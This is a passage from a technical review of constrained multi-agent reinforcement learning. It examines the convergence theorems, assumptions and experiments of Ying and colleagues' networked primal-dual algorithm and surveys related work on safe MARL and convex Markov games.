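The second term comes from truncation. Its exponent is 2κ because Err squares the gradient error. The truncation bound for a single agent's gradient does not grow with the number of agents. But Err covers all n gradients together, so its constant contains a factor of n unless the score of the joint policy has a bound independent of n.

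The second theorem (4.6) replaces exact values with estimates. For a target ε and a failure probability δ, it takes T of order ε^(−1.5), η of order ε^(−0.5), and a batch of order ε^(−2), apart from logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, some iteration then has

Err(θᵗ, μᵗ⁺¹) = O(ε) + O(φ₀^(2κ)).

The number of samples is the number of iterations times the batch size, ε^(−1.5) × ε^(−2) = ε^(−3.5), again up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is a thousand iterations of ten thousand runs each, ignoring constants. Because Err is a squared quantity, making the gradient ten times shorter takes ten million times as many samples. For DSAC, which has no constraints, the exponent is −2.5.

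The theorem sets the run length to H = log(1/ε). The logarithm must have base 1/γ, because the proof requires γ^(2H) to be of order ε². For ε = 0.01, this gives 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. Reading it as a natural logarithm would give fewer than five steps and, at γ = 0.9, miss over 60% of the discounted visits.

### What the estimates require

The second theorem also assumes that the agents can estimate their truncated Q-functions to within an error proportional to ε₀, using on the order of 1/ε₀² samples. Temporal-difference learning achieves this if the agents explore enough. From any starting point and under every policy the agents might use, the neighbourhood must reach each of its state-action combinations with probability at least σ after a fixed number of steps, which excludes deterministic policies.

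These probabilities sum to 1, so σ cannot exceed one over the number of combinations. For agents with two states and two actions on a line, a radius of 3 gives 16,384 combinations, so σ is at most 1/16,384. The number of samples in Ying and colleagues' error bound grows at least as fast as 1/σ², which here is at least about 270 million before other constants. The rate ε^(−3.5) treats 1/σ² as fixed, although it grows exponentially with the number of agents in a neighbourhood.

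The assumption is also slightly inconsistent. Truncated Q-functions can differ by up to c₀φ₀^κ depending on the values chosen for the distant agents. Temporal-difference learning is not given the values that the definition fixes, so it cannot match all these functions to arbitrary accuracy. The order of the theorem's bound is unchanged, because the extra error is no larger than the truncation error the bound already includes.

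A more serious problem is that the theorem covers entropy only in a smoothed form. To bound the error in the shadow rewards, the proof applies the second assumption to the estimated occupancy measure as well as the true one, and plain entropy violates that assumption whenever a batch misses a state.

### Why the dual step is large

The proof follows the quantity

Φ(θ) = min over μ in the box of [ L(θ, μ) + ‖μ‖²/(2η) ],

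which is exactly the penalised objective derived above. With exact gradients, the argument has four steps:

1. If the policy step η_θ is small enough, every iteration raises Φ by at least L₂²η times the squared length of the policy's move.
2. Φ is bounded, so the squared moves over T iterations add up to at most a constant divided by η.
3. The gradient is at most about 1/η_θ times as long as the move, and 1/η_θ grows in proportion to η. The average of X² is therefore of order η²/(ηT) = η/T.
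4. The update of the multipliers ensures Y ≤ √n·μ̄/η at every iteration, so Y² is of order 1/η².

A larger η reduces Y but slows the policies, because it makes the penalty steeper. The two terms balance when η/T = 1/η², which gives η = T^(1/3) and an error of order T^(−2/3). Ying and colleagues write that this rate equals the fastest known for the general class of problems with a non-concave maximisation and a convex minimisation. If T is not known in advance, letting η grow as t^(1/3) gives the same rate. Truncation adds a constant to the average of X².

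At this balance, the constraint violation is nμᵢ/η, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many iterations.

The prescribed policy step size η_θ can be tiny. It depends on the paper's constant L₂ = M_rM_π/(1−γ)², where M_r and M_π bound the shadow rewards and the scores. If both bounds are 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 100, then η_θ is at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. In practice a designer would tune the step size, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger steps.

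Algorithm 1 adjusts the multiplier fully to each new policy, while the policy moves in small steps. Other primal-dual methods move the multiplier slowly instead. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's tends to zero. The multiplier is then nearly constant while the policy updates, so results for unconstrained teams apply.

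This speed makes the multiplier sensitive to sampling noise, because the update rule multiplies any error in the estimated constraint by η/n. In the two-state example with η = 100, an error of 0.01 in the entropy changes the multiplier by 1, which is more than its resting value of 0.70. To keep the standard error of the multiplier at 0.07, the agent needs about 630,000 independent draws from the state distribution. With η = 10, it needs about 6,300. A slowly accumulating multiplier would average such errors over many iterations, but the memoryless rule has to average them out within each batch, so the theorem needs a batch of order ε^(−2).

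### One unidentified iteration

Ying and colleagues write in their abstract that the algorithm converges to a first-order stationary point (FOSP) at the rate T^(−2/3), but the theorem is narrower. The proof bounds the average of X² over all iterations, so X² must meet that bound in at least one iteration. The proof does not identify which one, and the last policy, which an engineer would normally deploy, may be worse.

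The averaging argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. The bound on Y holds at every iteration, so an iteration drawn at random has an expected error of the same order, and at most a tenth of the iterations can have an X² more than ten times the average. The agents would need to agree on the draw. They could instead choose the iteration with the shortest estimated gradient, but each agent has only its own part of that gradient, so they would have to add up the squared lengths across the network.

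Even an exact FOSP need not be a good solution, as when the two agents stay at "both go left" although "both go right" is better. The guarantee is also relative only to nearby κ-hop policies, so it does not include the team's loss from ignoring distant agents.

### How much violation a small error allows

Because the Lagrangian averages over agents, the derivative with respect to μᵢ is gᵢ/n. Suppose agent i violates its constraint by vᵢ and its multiplier is at least 1 below the cap. Raising μᵢ by 1 would lower the Lagrangian by vᵢ/n, so Y ≥ vᵢ/n. An ε-FOSP has Y ≤ √ε, and therefore

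vᵢ ≤ n√ε.

This bound is tight if only one agent violates its constraint and X is zero. With 20 agents and ε = 0.0001, one agent may miss an entropy floor by 0.2 nats, which is large given that the maximum entropy for two states is 0.69 nats. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01, the team would need ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and, ignoring constants, on the order of 10²³ samples, while a single agent would need 10¹⁴. The number of samples needed to keep the violation to at most v grows as (n/v)⁷.

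If the multiplier is at the cap, the error measure does not bound the violation, because μᵢ cannot rise and Y does not count the violation. Suppose μ̄ = 0.5 in the two-state example, below the required 0.721. With a large η, the policy settles at d(1) = 0.88 with an entropy of 0.37. Both X and Y are zero there, so Err is zero, but the policy misses the entropy floor by 0.13 nats, and raising η does not fix this.

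Ying and colleagues exclude this case in their lemma that Err = 0 implies an FOSP by requiring every multiplier to lie in the interior of its interval. The argument only needs multipliers below the cap, since a multiplier of zero is normal for a constraint with slack. The convergence theorems place no such condition on the iteration they identify. They assume that an FOSP with multipliers below the cap exists, but the algorithm may reach a different point.

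The proof uses the cap but does not require that FOSP to exist, so Err can become small even when the problem has no solution. No policy in the two-state example can meet an entropy floor of 0.8 nats. With μ̄ = 2 and η = 100, the agent still converges to d(1) = 0.62, where its multiplier is at the cap and Err is zero.

A higher cap fixes the first example, but there are infeasible stationary points that no cap removes. In the two-agent example, if both agents always choose 1, the cost is 1, twice the limit. If one agent changes its action, the other still causes the full cost, and both lose reward. The gradient therefore points toward choosing 1 for every value of the multiplier, even one that grows without limit. With η = 100 and μ̄ = 10, agents that both start with a probability above about 0.91 of choosing 1 end up always choosing it. The problem satisfies Slater's condition and has a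 feasible FOSP with a multiplier of only 0.41.

A multiplier at its cap after training is a warning sign, while one below the cap is more reassuring because the violation is then nμᵢ/η, apart from estimation error. The designer can also test the final policy directly by estimating every gᵢ from fresh runs.

### Whether the multipliers are bounded

The theorems require the designer to cap the multipliers at a level above their values at some first-order stationary point (FOSP). Ying and colleagues justify this with the bound that Slater's condition gives for a single learner, and that bound requires the set of achievable occupancy measures to be convex.

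Product policies generally fail this requirement, so bounded multipliers are still an assumption in the networked problem, and the designer has no formula for the cap μ̄. If the designer picks a very high cap to be safe, the bound on the truncation error grows with 1 + μ̄ and the allowed policy step shrinks.

### Later guarantees

Later papers strengthen parts of this guarantee, mostly under other assumptions. *Double Duality* (2024) claims the first provably sample-efficient algorithm for constrained nonlinear problems over occupancy measures. Its main contribution is to handle nonlinear utilities and exploration together. It addresses a single learner and does not cover product policies or local communication.

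*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies convergence at the last iteration rather than at an unidentified one. It considers cumulative rewards and adds an entropy term to the objective. This term makes the dual function differentiable and avoids the ties that make policies change abruptly when the multiplier crosses a critical value. But the analysis optimises over all occupancy measures that satisfy the flow equations, and independent agents cannot produce all of them.

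For teams, *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps separate Q-functions for reward and constraint. Neither learning target depends on the multiplier, so the estimates converge regardless of how the multiplier changes. The multiplier changes more slowly than the estimates, and its average over the agents converges to the dual optimum, according to the paper's theorem. The paper then infers from strong duality that the resulting policy is optimal, but this inference needs a further argument to rule out ties like the one in the example with a cap of 7 visits.

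Two other methods use only local information. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) proposes Scal-MAPPO-L, a scalable version of MAPPO-Lagrangian, and reports that training with local interactions can still improve reward and satisfy safety constraints on benchmark tasks. Dai and colleagues' method handles only cumulative rewards, and they also prove convergence only to a stationary policy.

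## What the experiments show

Ying and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 in three simulated environments where agents maximise a cumulative reward subject to general-utility constraints. Two environments set a floor on the entropy of each agent's state distribution, and the third requires each agent to act predictably. They varied the communication radius κ, the constraint threshold c and the dual step size η one at a time. They report most results as learning curves, so many of the comparisons are qualitative.

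### A line of ten agents

The simplest environment is a line of ten agents, each with two states and two actions. Action 0 takes an inner agent to state 0. Action 1 takes it to state 1 with certainty if the next agent is in state 1, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. The last agent's state depends only on its own action, and agent 1 copies agent 2's state. For each step in state 1, agent 1 earns 1 and every other agent earns 0.1. Without constraints, every agent should therefore always choose action 1.

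The agents started with random policies, which easily satisfied the entropy floor. Their entropy then fell as they chose action 1 more often, until the floor stopped them. Communication radii of 1, 2 and 5 gave similar results, while agents without communication (κ = 0) earned slightly less and violated the floor more during training. These results are unsurprising, because agent 2 controls the team's largest reward but needs only one link to learn about it. A higher floor lowered the reward. Step sizes (η) of 2, 3 and 10 performed about equally well, but η = 1 gave the constraint too little weight, and η = 0 removes it.

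These values of η cannot be on the same scale as in the published update rule. With ten agents and η = 10, the rule sets each multiplier equal to the violation, which is at most 0.69. With γ = 0.99, an inner agent gains a cumulative reward of 10 by always being in state 1 instead of never. Getting it to spend only 80% of its time there would take a multiplier of about 7. The experiments must therefore have scaled the rewards or constraints differently.

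The environment also violates the assumption of spatial correlation decay. An inner agent's action can fully determine its next state, so when γ = 0.99 the assumption allows all other agents a combined influence of only 0.02. Its neighbour's state alone adds more than 0.4. The convergence theorems therefore do not cover this test, although the algorithm worked well in it.

### Pistonball

In Pistonball, a row of ten pistons has to move a ball from the right wall to the left. Each piston is an agent that can move up, move down or stay still. It observes the ball's position and speed when the ball is nearby, and otherwise only whether the ball is to its left or right. A piston receives a reward when the ball above it moves left, and a penalty twice as large when the ball moves right. It also receives a penalty if the ball stays in one place for more than three steps.

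Without an entropy floor, training sometimes ended with all pistons at the bottom and the ball drifting slowly left on its initial speed. Raising the floor from 1.5 to 2.0 increased the reward, but raising it to 2.5 reduced it. If the entropy uses the natural logarithm, these floors correspond to dividing time evenly among about 4.5, 7.4 and 12 local states.

A stricter constraint only removes policies, so it cannot improve the true optimum. The initial rise in reward therefore suggests that training under the lower floor stopped at poor policies and the stricter floor helped the agents escape them. This benefits exploration rather than safety, and an entropy bonus in the reward might have had the same effect.

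The floor also has a visible drawback. Ying and colleagues show one learned policy, with κ = 3, c = 2 and η = 100, at three moments. The pistons on the right form a slope that sends the ball quickly to the left, but the pistons at the far left still block its path. They have not yet detected the ball and are moving mostly at random to satisfy the floor. They move out of the way only when the ball comes close.

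Communication radii of κ = 2 and κ = 3 gave higher rewards than no communication. With κ = 2, three pistons on the right learned to hold the ball up despite a time penalty, which gave the next piston more freedom to move. Constraint violations stayed low at every radius because a piston can raise its own entropy without help from the others. Larger dual step sizes, up to 100, reduced violations further but slightly lowered rewards.

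The effect of the radius on learning speed is less clear. With 20 pistons, κ = 3 needed fewer iterations than κ = 1 to reach a similar result. With 10 pistons, κ = 3 learned more slowly at first, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the larger input.

### Wireless access

The third environment has 25 users on a 5-by-5 grid and 16 access points located between them. New packets arrive at random and expire after three periods. In each period, a user can send its oldest packet to one of up to four nearby access points or send nothing. A transmission can succeed only if no other user chooses the same access point, and even then it may fail at random.

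The constraint favors predictable behavior by requiring half the sum of the squares of a user's action frequencies to be at least c. With five actions, this quantity ranges from 0.1 for a user that takes each action equally often to 0.5 for one that always takes the same action. When c is 0.2, the most frequent action must make up at least 44% of the user's actions, and when c is 0.3, it must make up at least 72%.

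The stricter threshold of 0.3 gave the higher return, because predictable users are easier to avoid. Communication with direct neighbours (κ = 1) clearly outperformed no communication. The dual step size η mattered more here than in the other environments. With η = 1 the users violated the constraint substantially, and with η = 10 they got stuck in poor policies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a fairly large η is necessary, and the successful policy they illustrate uses η = 100.

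In that policy, each user always repeats one action, and no two users share an access point. Some users never send anything or always choose access points that do not exist. With 16 access points for 25 users, at least nine users never deliver a packet. This avoids collisions and satisfies the predictability constraint, but it would be unacceptable to those users. Requiring a minimum reward for each user would rule it out.

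None of these nonlinear constraints directly prevents harm. A piston with low entropy does no damage, and an unpredictable transmitter matters only because it causes collisions, which already lower the reward. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can enforce nonlinear requirements, but they do not test it on a hazard.

### Comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian

Ying and colleagues compared their method with MAPPO-Lagrangian, an existing algorithm that extends PPO to teams of agents and uses a Lagrange multiplier to weigh estimated costs against rewards. Because MAPPO-Lagrangian handles only cumulative constraints, the comparison uses limits on the pistons' cumulative height and on how often users transmit. The comparison therefore does not test general utilities.

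The original MAPPO-Lagrangian gives every agent global information. Ying and colleagues also built two decentralised versions, in which each agent sees only its neighbourhood. Each agent maximises its own reward in one version and the total reward of its neighbourhood in the other.

| Method | Pistonball return | Pistonball violation | Wireless return | Wireless violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 51.8 ± 1.3 | 0.049 | 3.37 ± 0.11 | 0.19 |
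| MAPPO-Lagrangian, global information | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 0.069 | 3.35 ± 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Decentralised, neighbourhood reward | 48.2 ± 6.2 | 0.218 | 3.11 ± 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Decentralised, own reward | 41.1 ± 18.8 | 0.093 | 3.15 ± 0.61 | 1.58 |

The experiments suggest that Algorithm 1 roughly matched a centralised method while using only local information. Ying and colleagues make the stronger claim that it consistently outperforms the baselines. Its average return is the highest in both environments, but it leads the centralised version by only 1.2 in Pistonball and 0.03 in the wireless task, both well within the reported spread. Its constraint violations are also lower, by about half in the wireless task, but the table gives no spread for them.

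The advantage over the decentralised versions is clearer. In the wireless task, their violations were six and eight times as large, and their returns varied much more between runs. However, both versions are simple adaptations of an algorithm designed for global information. Zhang and co-authors' later Scal-MAPPO-L, designed for local interactions, would be a stronger baseline.

MAPPO-Lagrangian is also sensitive to its settings. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that the official code updates the multiplier with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. At that rate, exceeding a limit by 10 at each of 10,000 updates would change the multiplier by 0.01, so its initial value largely determines the result. In that paper's tests, with three random seeds, an initial value of 1 led to frequent violations, while a value of 5 made the agents safe but poor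 at their tasks. A much higher learning rate made training less stable. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) accordingly runs the baseline at several multiplier settings. The hyperparameter table of Ying and colleagues covers only their own algorithm, so it is hard to judge how well they tuned the baseline.

Results also depend on the amount of training. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tests MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. After a million interactions, the algorithm met tight cost limits on two of three tasks, but with very low rewards. After ten million, it met all three limits with much higher rewards. A low cost early in training may therefore mean only that the robot has not yet learned to move.

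### General utilities against a fixed penalty

One experiment directly tests the benefit of general utilities. Ying and colleagues used the wireless task again but required high entropy, which conflicts with the objective because users who act randomly collide. They compared Algorithm 1, with η = 200, to a method that adds the entropy of the next action to the training objective with a fixed coefficient.

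The goal was a high return with a total violation below 1, or 0.04 per user on average. Algorithm 1 achieved this after a simple grid search. With a coefficient of 0.025, the fixed-penalty method earned less than Algorithm 1 and still exceeded the violation limit. Lowering the coefficient to 0.024 raised its return above Algorithm 1's, but its violation was far above 1. After an extensive search, Ying and colleagues found no coefficient that gave both a high return and a small violation.

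One would expect such sensitivity to a 4% change if a small change in a fixed weight can move the optimum to a very different policy. The sensitivity could also partly reflect variation between runs, since the experiments used few seeds.

The baseline also differs from Algorithm 1 in two ways. Its penalty measures the randomness of individual actions, while Algorithm 1 constrains a function of the occupancy measure. The penalty's weight is also fixed, whereas the multiplier in Algorithm 1 grows with the violation. The advantage may therefore come from the adaptive weight rather than the general utility. Running the baseline with a fixed weight on the same function of the occupancy measure would separate the two explanations.

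### Tuning and sample size

Ying and colleagues chose their settings by random search over a grid. For each experiment, they kept the combination with the best trade-off between return and constraint violation, then ran it with three to six random seeds. They therefore selected the settings on the same measures that the paper reports, and they ran too few seeds to show much about rare failures.

The grid for Pistonball and the wireless task also includes the discount factor γ. This is unusual, because γ is part of the definition of the occupancy measure, so changing it changes the constraint. In the earlier two-state example, the policy "always choose 1" has an entropy of 0.33 nats for γ = 0.8, 0.20 for γ = 0.9 and 0.03 for γ = 0.99. This policy would satisfy an entropy floor of 0.3 nats for γ = 0.8 but violate it for the other two values. In an application, the designer should fix γ before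 tuning the algorithm.

The runs are also short for some of these discount factors. In the line environment, they last 125 steps with γ = 0.99, which omits 28% of the discounted visits. The published estimator does not correct for the missing visits, so the estimated state probabilities sum to only 0.72. The entropy formula then gives 0.24 nats for an agent that never leaves state 1, whose true entropy is zero. For an agent that spends 80% of its time in one state, it gives 0.60 instead of 0.50. If the experiments used these formulas as printed, the floor was more lenient than it appears. The wireless runs last only 12 steps, which omits 1% of the visits for γ = 0.7 but 28% for γ = 0.9.

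The algorithm needed far less data than its theorem suggests. The line experiment used 400 iterations with five runs each, or 250,000 steps per agent for the main batches, whereas the theorem uses ten thousand runs per iteration for a target error of 0.01. This is encouraging for practical use, but it means the theorem does not explain the observed performance.

Independent evidence is limited. The comparison by Dai and colleagues used only cumulative constraints.

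### Entropy and safety in other multi-agent studies

Other researchers have combined entropy with safety constraints for teams, usually by adding entropy to the reward. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 50% fewer unsafe behaviours. Its method, E2C, gives agents a bonus for making unfamiliar observations and limits the cumulative cost of collisions. The safety requirement is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and entropy only encourages exploration.

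The 2025 paper is an extended abstract whose only plot covers two small tasks. The evidence for the 50% figure is in the full study, *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024), where teams of 6 to 10 rovers had to observe points of interest together without colliding. Averaged over ten runs per method, E2C earned about as much reward as ordinary MAPPO and halved the collision cost.

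However, ordinary MAPPO has no safety constraint, so the constraint alone could explain the reduction. In a test with six rovers, Aydeniz and colleagues compared E2C with a constrained version of MAPPO without an entropy bonus. The version without the bonus had slightly lower costs but performed the task much worse. The bonus thus seems to help agents remain useful under a constraint rather than make them safer. In two other tasks, constrained agents without the bonus often stood still to avoid collisions.

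The bonus also differs from an entropy floor on the occupancy measure because it does not guarantee a minimum. It encourages variety within each episode by having each agent compare its current observation with earlier ones.

Aydeniz and colleagues found that the more common bonus for random *actions* was harmful under strict limits. When the rovers had a cost threshold of 2, agents with this bonus performed worst and failed to meet the limit, so their multipliers kept growing.

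In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues obtained better results with random actions. Their method, WCMASAC, combines an action-entropy bonus with a limit on the average of the worst cost outcomes. In six simulated-robot tasks with speed limits, it earned more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian and stayed within the limits. Its costs were slightly higher in three tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to exploration. The experiments do not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two methods also use different learning algorithms and WCMASAC was not tested without the bonus. Random actions may also be less dangerous for a robot with a speed limit than for rovers that can collide.

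The studies also differ on whether to constrain each agent or the whole team. Aydeniz and colleagues found that a shared collision limit worked better than individual limits as the number of rovers grew. But an agent cannot tell how much of a shared penalty it caused. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a payload towards an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections can conflict and leave them deadlocked, even though one robot pushing sideways would be enough.

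SafeDiSTL measures the worst violation in each run. Whenever it rises, the method assigns each agent a cost proportional to its sensitivity, meaning how strongly its actions affect the violation. If the worst violation rises by 0.5 and three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their costs are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15, which still average 0.5. In the payload task, Zheng and colleagues report 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as constrained baselines. The method needs a differentiable model of the environment to compute the sensitivities.

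## Agents with competing goals

Two operators that share a radio band each maximise their own objective instead of a common average. A *Markov game* models this with the same states, actions and transitions as the team problem, but a separate objective for each agent. Usually no policy is best for every agent, so the standard goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a product policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

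An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the earlier game, going right together earns a higher reward than going left together, but "both go left" is also an equilibrium.

### Sharing a capacity limit

When agents share a constraint, one agent's choices can change what another is allowed to do. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, the joint policy satisfies the constraints, and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying them. According to *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025), Debreu introduced games with coupled constraints in 1952, and Rosen proved in 1965 that equilibria exist when all players face the same constraints and each player's utility is concave in its own choice. Rosen's theorem also requires the set of allowed joint choices to be convex.

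Suppose two agents each act in their own copy of the two-state environment, and being in state 1 means using a shared link. They spend fractions x and y of their discounted time in state 1, each between 0.05 and 0.95. Each agent wants as much time on the link as possible, but their combined use must satisfy x + y ≤ 1. Every split with x + y = 1 is then a generalised Nash equilibrium, whereas the only equilibrium without the limit is x = y = 0.95. Even (0.95, 0.05) is an equilibrium under the limit, because the second agent cannot take more without breaking it and the first has no reason to give anything up.

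Using the same multiplier for every agent can narrow the choice of equilibria. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) adds a "dual player" that sets this multiplier for the shared constraint. The equilibrium is then unique if the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that each agent's marginal reward responds more to its own choice than to the others'. The link example is not strongly monotone, because its rewards are linear. With a multiplier of 1, both agents are indifferent and every split remains possible.

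If the utilities are ln x and ln y instead, the common price leads to an equal split. Tripling the first agent's utility does not change its preferences, but it moves the split to 0.75 and 0.25. So a designer who charges a common price is also deciding how to compare the agents' utilities.

### Convex Markov games

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) introduced general utilities to this setting. Each agent's utility is continuous and concave in its own occupancy measure and may also depend on the other agents' policies. This measure records the joint state and the agent's own action, whereas λᵢ in the networked problem records only the agent's local state. With linear utilities, the model is an ordinary Markov game.

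Fink proved in 1964 that ordinary discounted Markov games have equilibria. His proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each agent's best responses to form a convex set. Ordinary rewards meet this requirement because a best response uses only optimal actions in each state, and so does the average of two best responses.

With a concave utility, the average of two optimal policies may not be optimal. Suppose an agent's utility in the two-state environment is −(switches − 3)², where "switches" is the discounted number of switches between states. This utility is concave in λ and highest at 3 switches. Choosing action 1 with probability 1/6 in both states gives 3 switches, and so does choosing it with probability 5/6. Averaging these two policies gives a probability of 1/2, which produces 5 switches and a utility of −4. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy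 that switches with probability 0.3 from either state and makes exactly 3 switches.

Treating occupancy measures as the agents' choices does not solve the problem, because the measures one agent can achieve depend on the others' policies.

The existence proof of Gemp and colleagues relies on contractibility, a weaker property than convexity. A set is *contractible* if it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. Any convex set can shrink this way along straight lines, and the set of best responses is convex in occupancy space. If every state has positive initial probability, occupancy measures and policies correspond one to one and continuously. The set of best responses is then contractible in policy space too, although the lines become curves. In the example, one such curve joins the policies with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6 and passes through the one that switches with probability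 0.3. A theorem of Debreu then guarantees an equilibrium in which each agent follows a single policy.

It is easier to prove that an equilibrium exists if agents may draw their policies at random. But an agent would then have to learn a distribution over a continuum of policies, which Gemp and colleagues consider impractical.

### Stationary points as equilibria

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, let each agent's utility depend on all the agents' occupancy measures, provided the utility is jointly concave in those measures. A team can then try to match its average occupancy measure to a target coverage of an area. Joint concavity rules out some interactions, such as the product of two agents' measures.

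The main result is that one agent's largest possible gain from changing its policy is at most a constant C times its largest first-order gain. Because the utility is concave, the change in utility is at most the change in the cumulative shadow reward. With the other policies fixed, maximising that reward is an ordinary single-agent problem, and a bound of this kind was already known for such problems. C is at most 1/((1−γ)·minₛ ρ(s)), which equals 20 in the two-state example.

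A joint policy at which no agent has a first-order gain is therefore a Nash equilibrium. This also gives a shorter proof that an equilibrium exists. A gradient step followed by projection onto the allowed policies maps a compact convex set continuously to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Every such fixed point is an equilibrium.

The result also helps to interpret the first-order stationary points in Ying and colleagues' cooperative problem. Suppose that f and g are concave, every agent observes the joint state and sets its action probabilities directly, and every state has positive initial probability. At an exact stationary point with all multipliers below the cap, each agent's policy maximises the Lagrangian given the others' policies. The constraints hold, and each multiplier is zero unless its constraint is tight, so the Lagrangian equals the team's objective there.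 If one agent changes its policy and the constraints still hold, the new objective is at most the new Lagrangian, which is at most the original objective. The point is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium. The argument does not apply to κ-hop policies that depend on only part of the joint state.

### Algorithms and rates

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in ordinary Markov games, which means no efficient general method is known or expected. The available guarantees therefore apply to special classes of games.

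In a *potential game*, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function Φ of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that agent's utility. Examples include teams with a common objective and some traffic congestion problems. For these games, Barakat and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient steps bring the average gap to equilibrium below ε in O(ε⁻²) iterations with exact gradients. Learning from samples takes Õ(ε⁻⁴) steps with a simulator that can start in any state and Õ(ε⁻⁵) without one. The iteration bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions rather than with the number of joint actions. For ten agents with two actions each, these are 20 and 1,024. In general, however, every agent must send its estimated occupancy measure to all the others.

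In a *zero-sum game*, one agent maximises the utility that the other minimises, and plain gradient steps can cycle forever. Matching pennies is a simple example. Let x and y, both between −1 and 1, measure how far the first and second players lean towards heads, and suppose the first player pays the second xy. The second player's best response jumps from −1 to 1 as x rises past zero.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) removes such jumps by subtracting (c/2)‖λ₂‖² from the utility, where λ₂ is the maximising player's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. In matching pennies, this subtracts cy²/4 plus a constant. For small x, the best response becomes y = 2x/c and the first player's loss becomes x²/c, which gradient steps reduce to zero. The multiplier rule of Ying and colleagues likewise uses a squared term in μ, which makes the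 multipliers respond smoothly to the policies.

In one version of the algorithm, one player nearly solves its problem before the other takes a step, while in the second version the players alternate steps. Both versions find an ε-approximate equilibrium with a number of iterations and samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1−γ), the number of states and the total number of actions. According to Kalogiannis and colleagues, these are the first global convergence guarantees for two-player zero-sum convex Markov games. The proof assumes that every state has positive initial probability.

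### A warehouse experiment

Gemp and colleagues offer a practical method for games with any number of agents and any mix of interests, but it has no convergence guarantee. It aims to reduce the *exploitability* of a joint policy, which is the most that any agent could gain by deviating. Computing this exactly means solving a convex program for each agent, so the method instead minimises an upper bound based on the agents' utility gradients. The computation is centralised and requires the transition probabilities.

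In one test, two robots collect packages at a central pickup point and deliver them elsewhere. Moving fast is dangerous when both are at the pickup point. Let q be the share of discounted time in which a robot moves fast while both are there. Its utility is its cumulative reward minus

100 · max{0, q − 0.10}.

With this penalty, the robots moved fast 42% of the time when both were at the pickup point, down from 69% without it. They still moved fast everywhere else. Exploitability was at most 0.001 without the penalty and 0.034 with it.

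The 42% is consistent with the 10% threshold because q is a share of all discounted time. The robots stay within the threshold if they are together at the pickup point for at most 24% of all discounted time. But the threshold is not a hard constraint, and a robot would exceed it if the extra deliveries were worth more than 100 per unit of q.

### Potential games with shared constraints

Altman and Shwartz were the first to study constrained Markov games with finitely many states and actions, according to *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021). Much of the work that followed concerns the existence of equilibria, and learning methods for unknown environments came later.

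Alatur and colleagues study potential games in which all agents share limits on cumulative costs. The costs depend on the joint state and action, so the constraints are linear in the joint occupancy measure. A policy that maximises the potential function Φ within the limits is a generalised Nash equilibrium, because any change of policy that helped one agent and stayed within the limits would also raise Φ.

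Alatur and colleagues avoid a primal-dual method because of the duality gap for product policies. In their two-agent example, the highest reward achievable under the constraint is about 3.09, while the dual value is 3.5. At the optimal multiplier, one pair of policies that maximises the Lagrangian violates the constraint.

The CA-CMPG algorithm starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent solves a single-agent CMDP to find a near-best response that satisfies the constraints while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy, and the algorithm stops when no gain exceeds ε/2. Every accepted policy satisfies the constraints, and every change raises Φ by more than ε/2, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

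The result depends heavily on the starting point. In the link example, suppose both agents start with a share of 0.05. Each could gain 0.90, so the algorithm picks one, whose share rises to 0.95. The other agent then has no allowed improvement, and the algorithm stops at the most unequal equilibrium.

With a simulator, CA-CMPG needs Õ(H⁸/(ε³ζ²)) samples, where H is the length of an episode and ζ is the slack of the safest policy. For H = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1, that is 10¹³ samples, ignoring constants. If the agents must also satisfy the constraints while they explore, the bound rises to Õ(H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²)), where c is at most ζ.

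### Opponents with a common budget

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do use a primal-dual method for competing agents. Two players with opposite goals share one budget,

⟨q₁, g⟩ + ⟨q₂, h⟩ ≤ b,

where q₁ and q₂ are their occupancy measures over an episode. The constraint is shared and linear.

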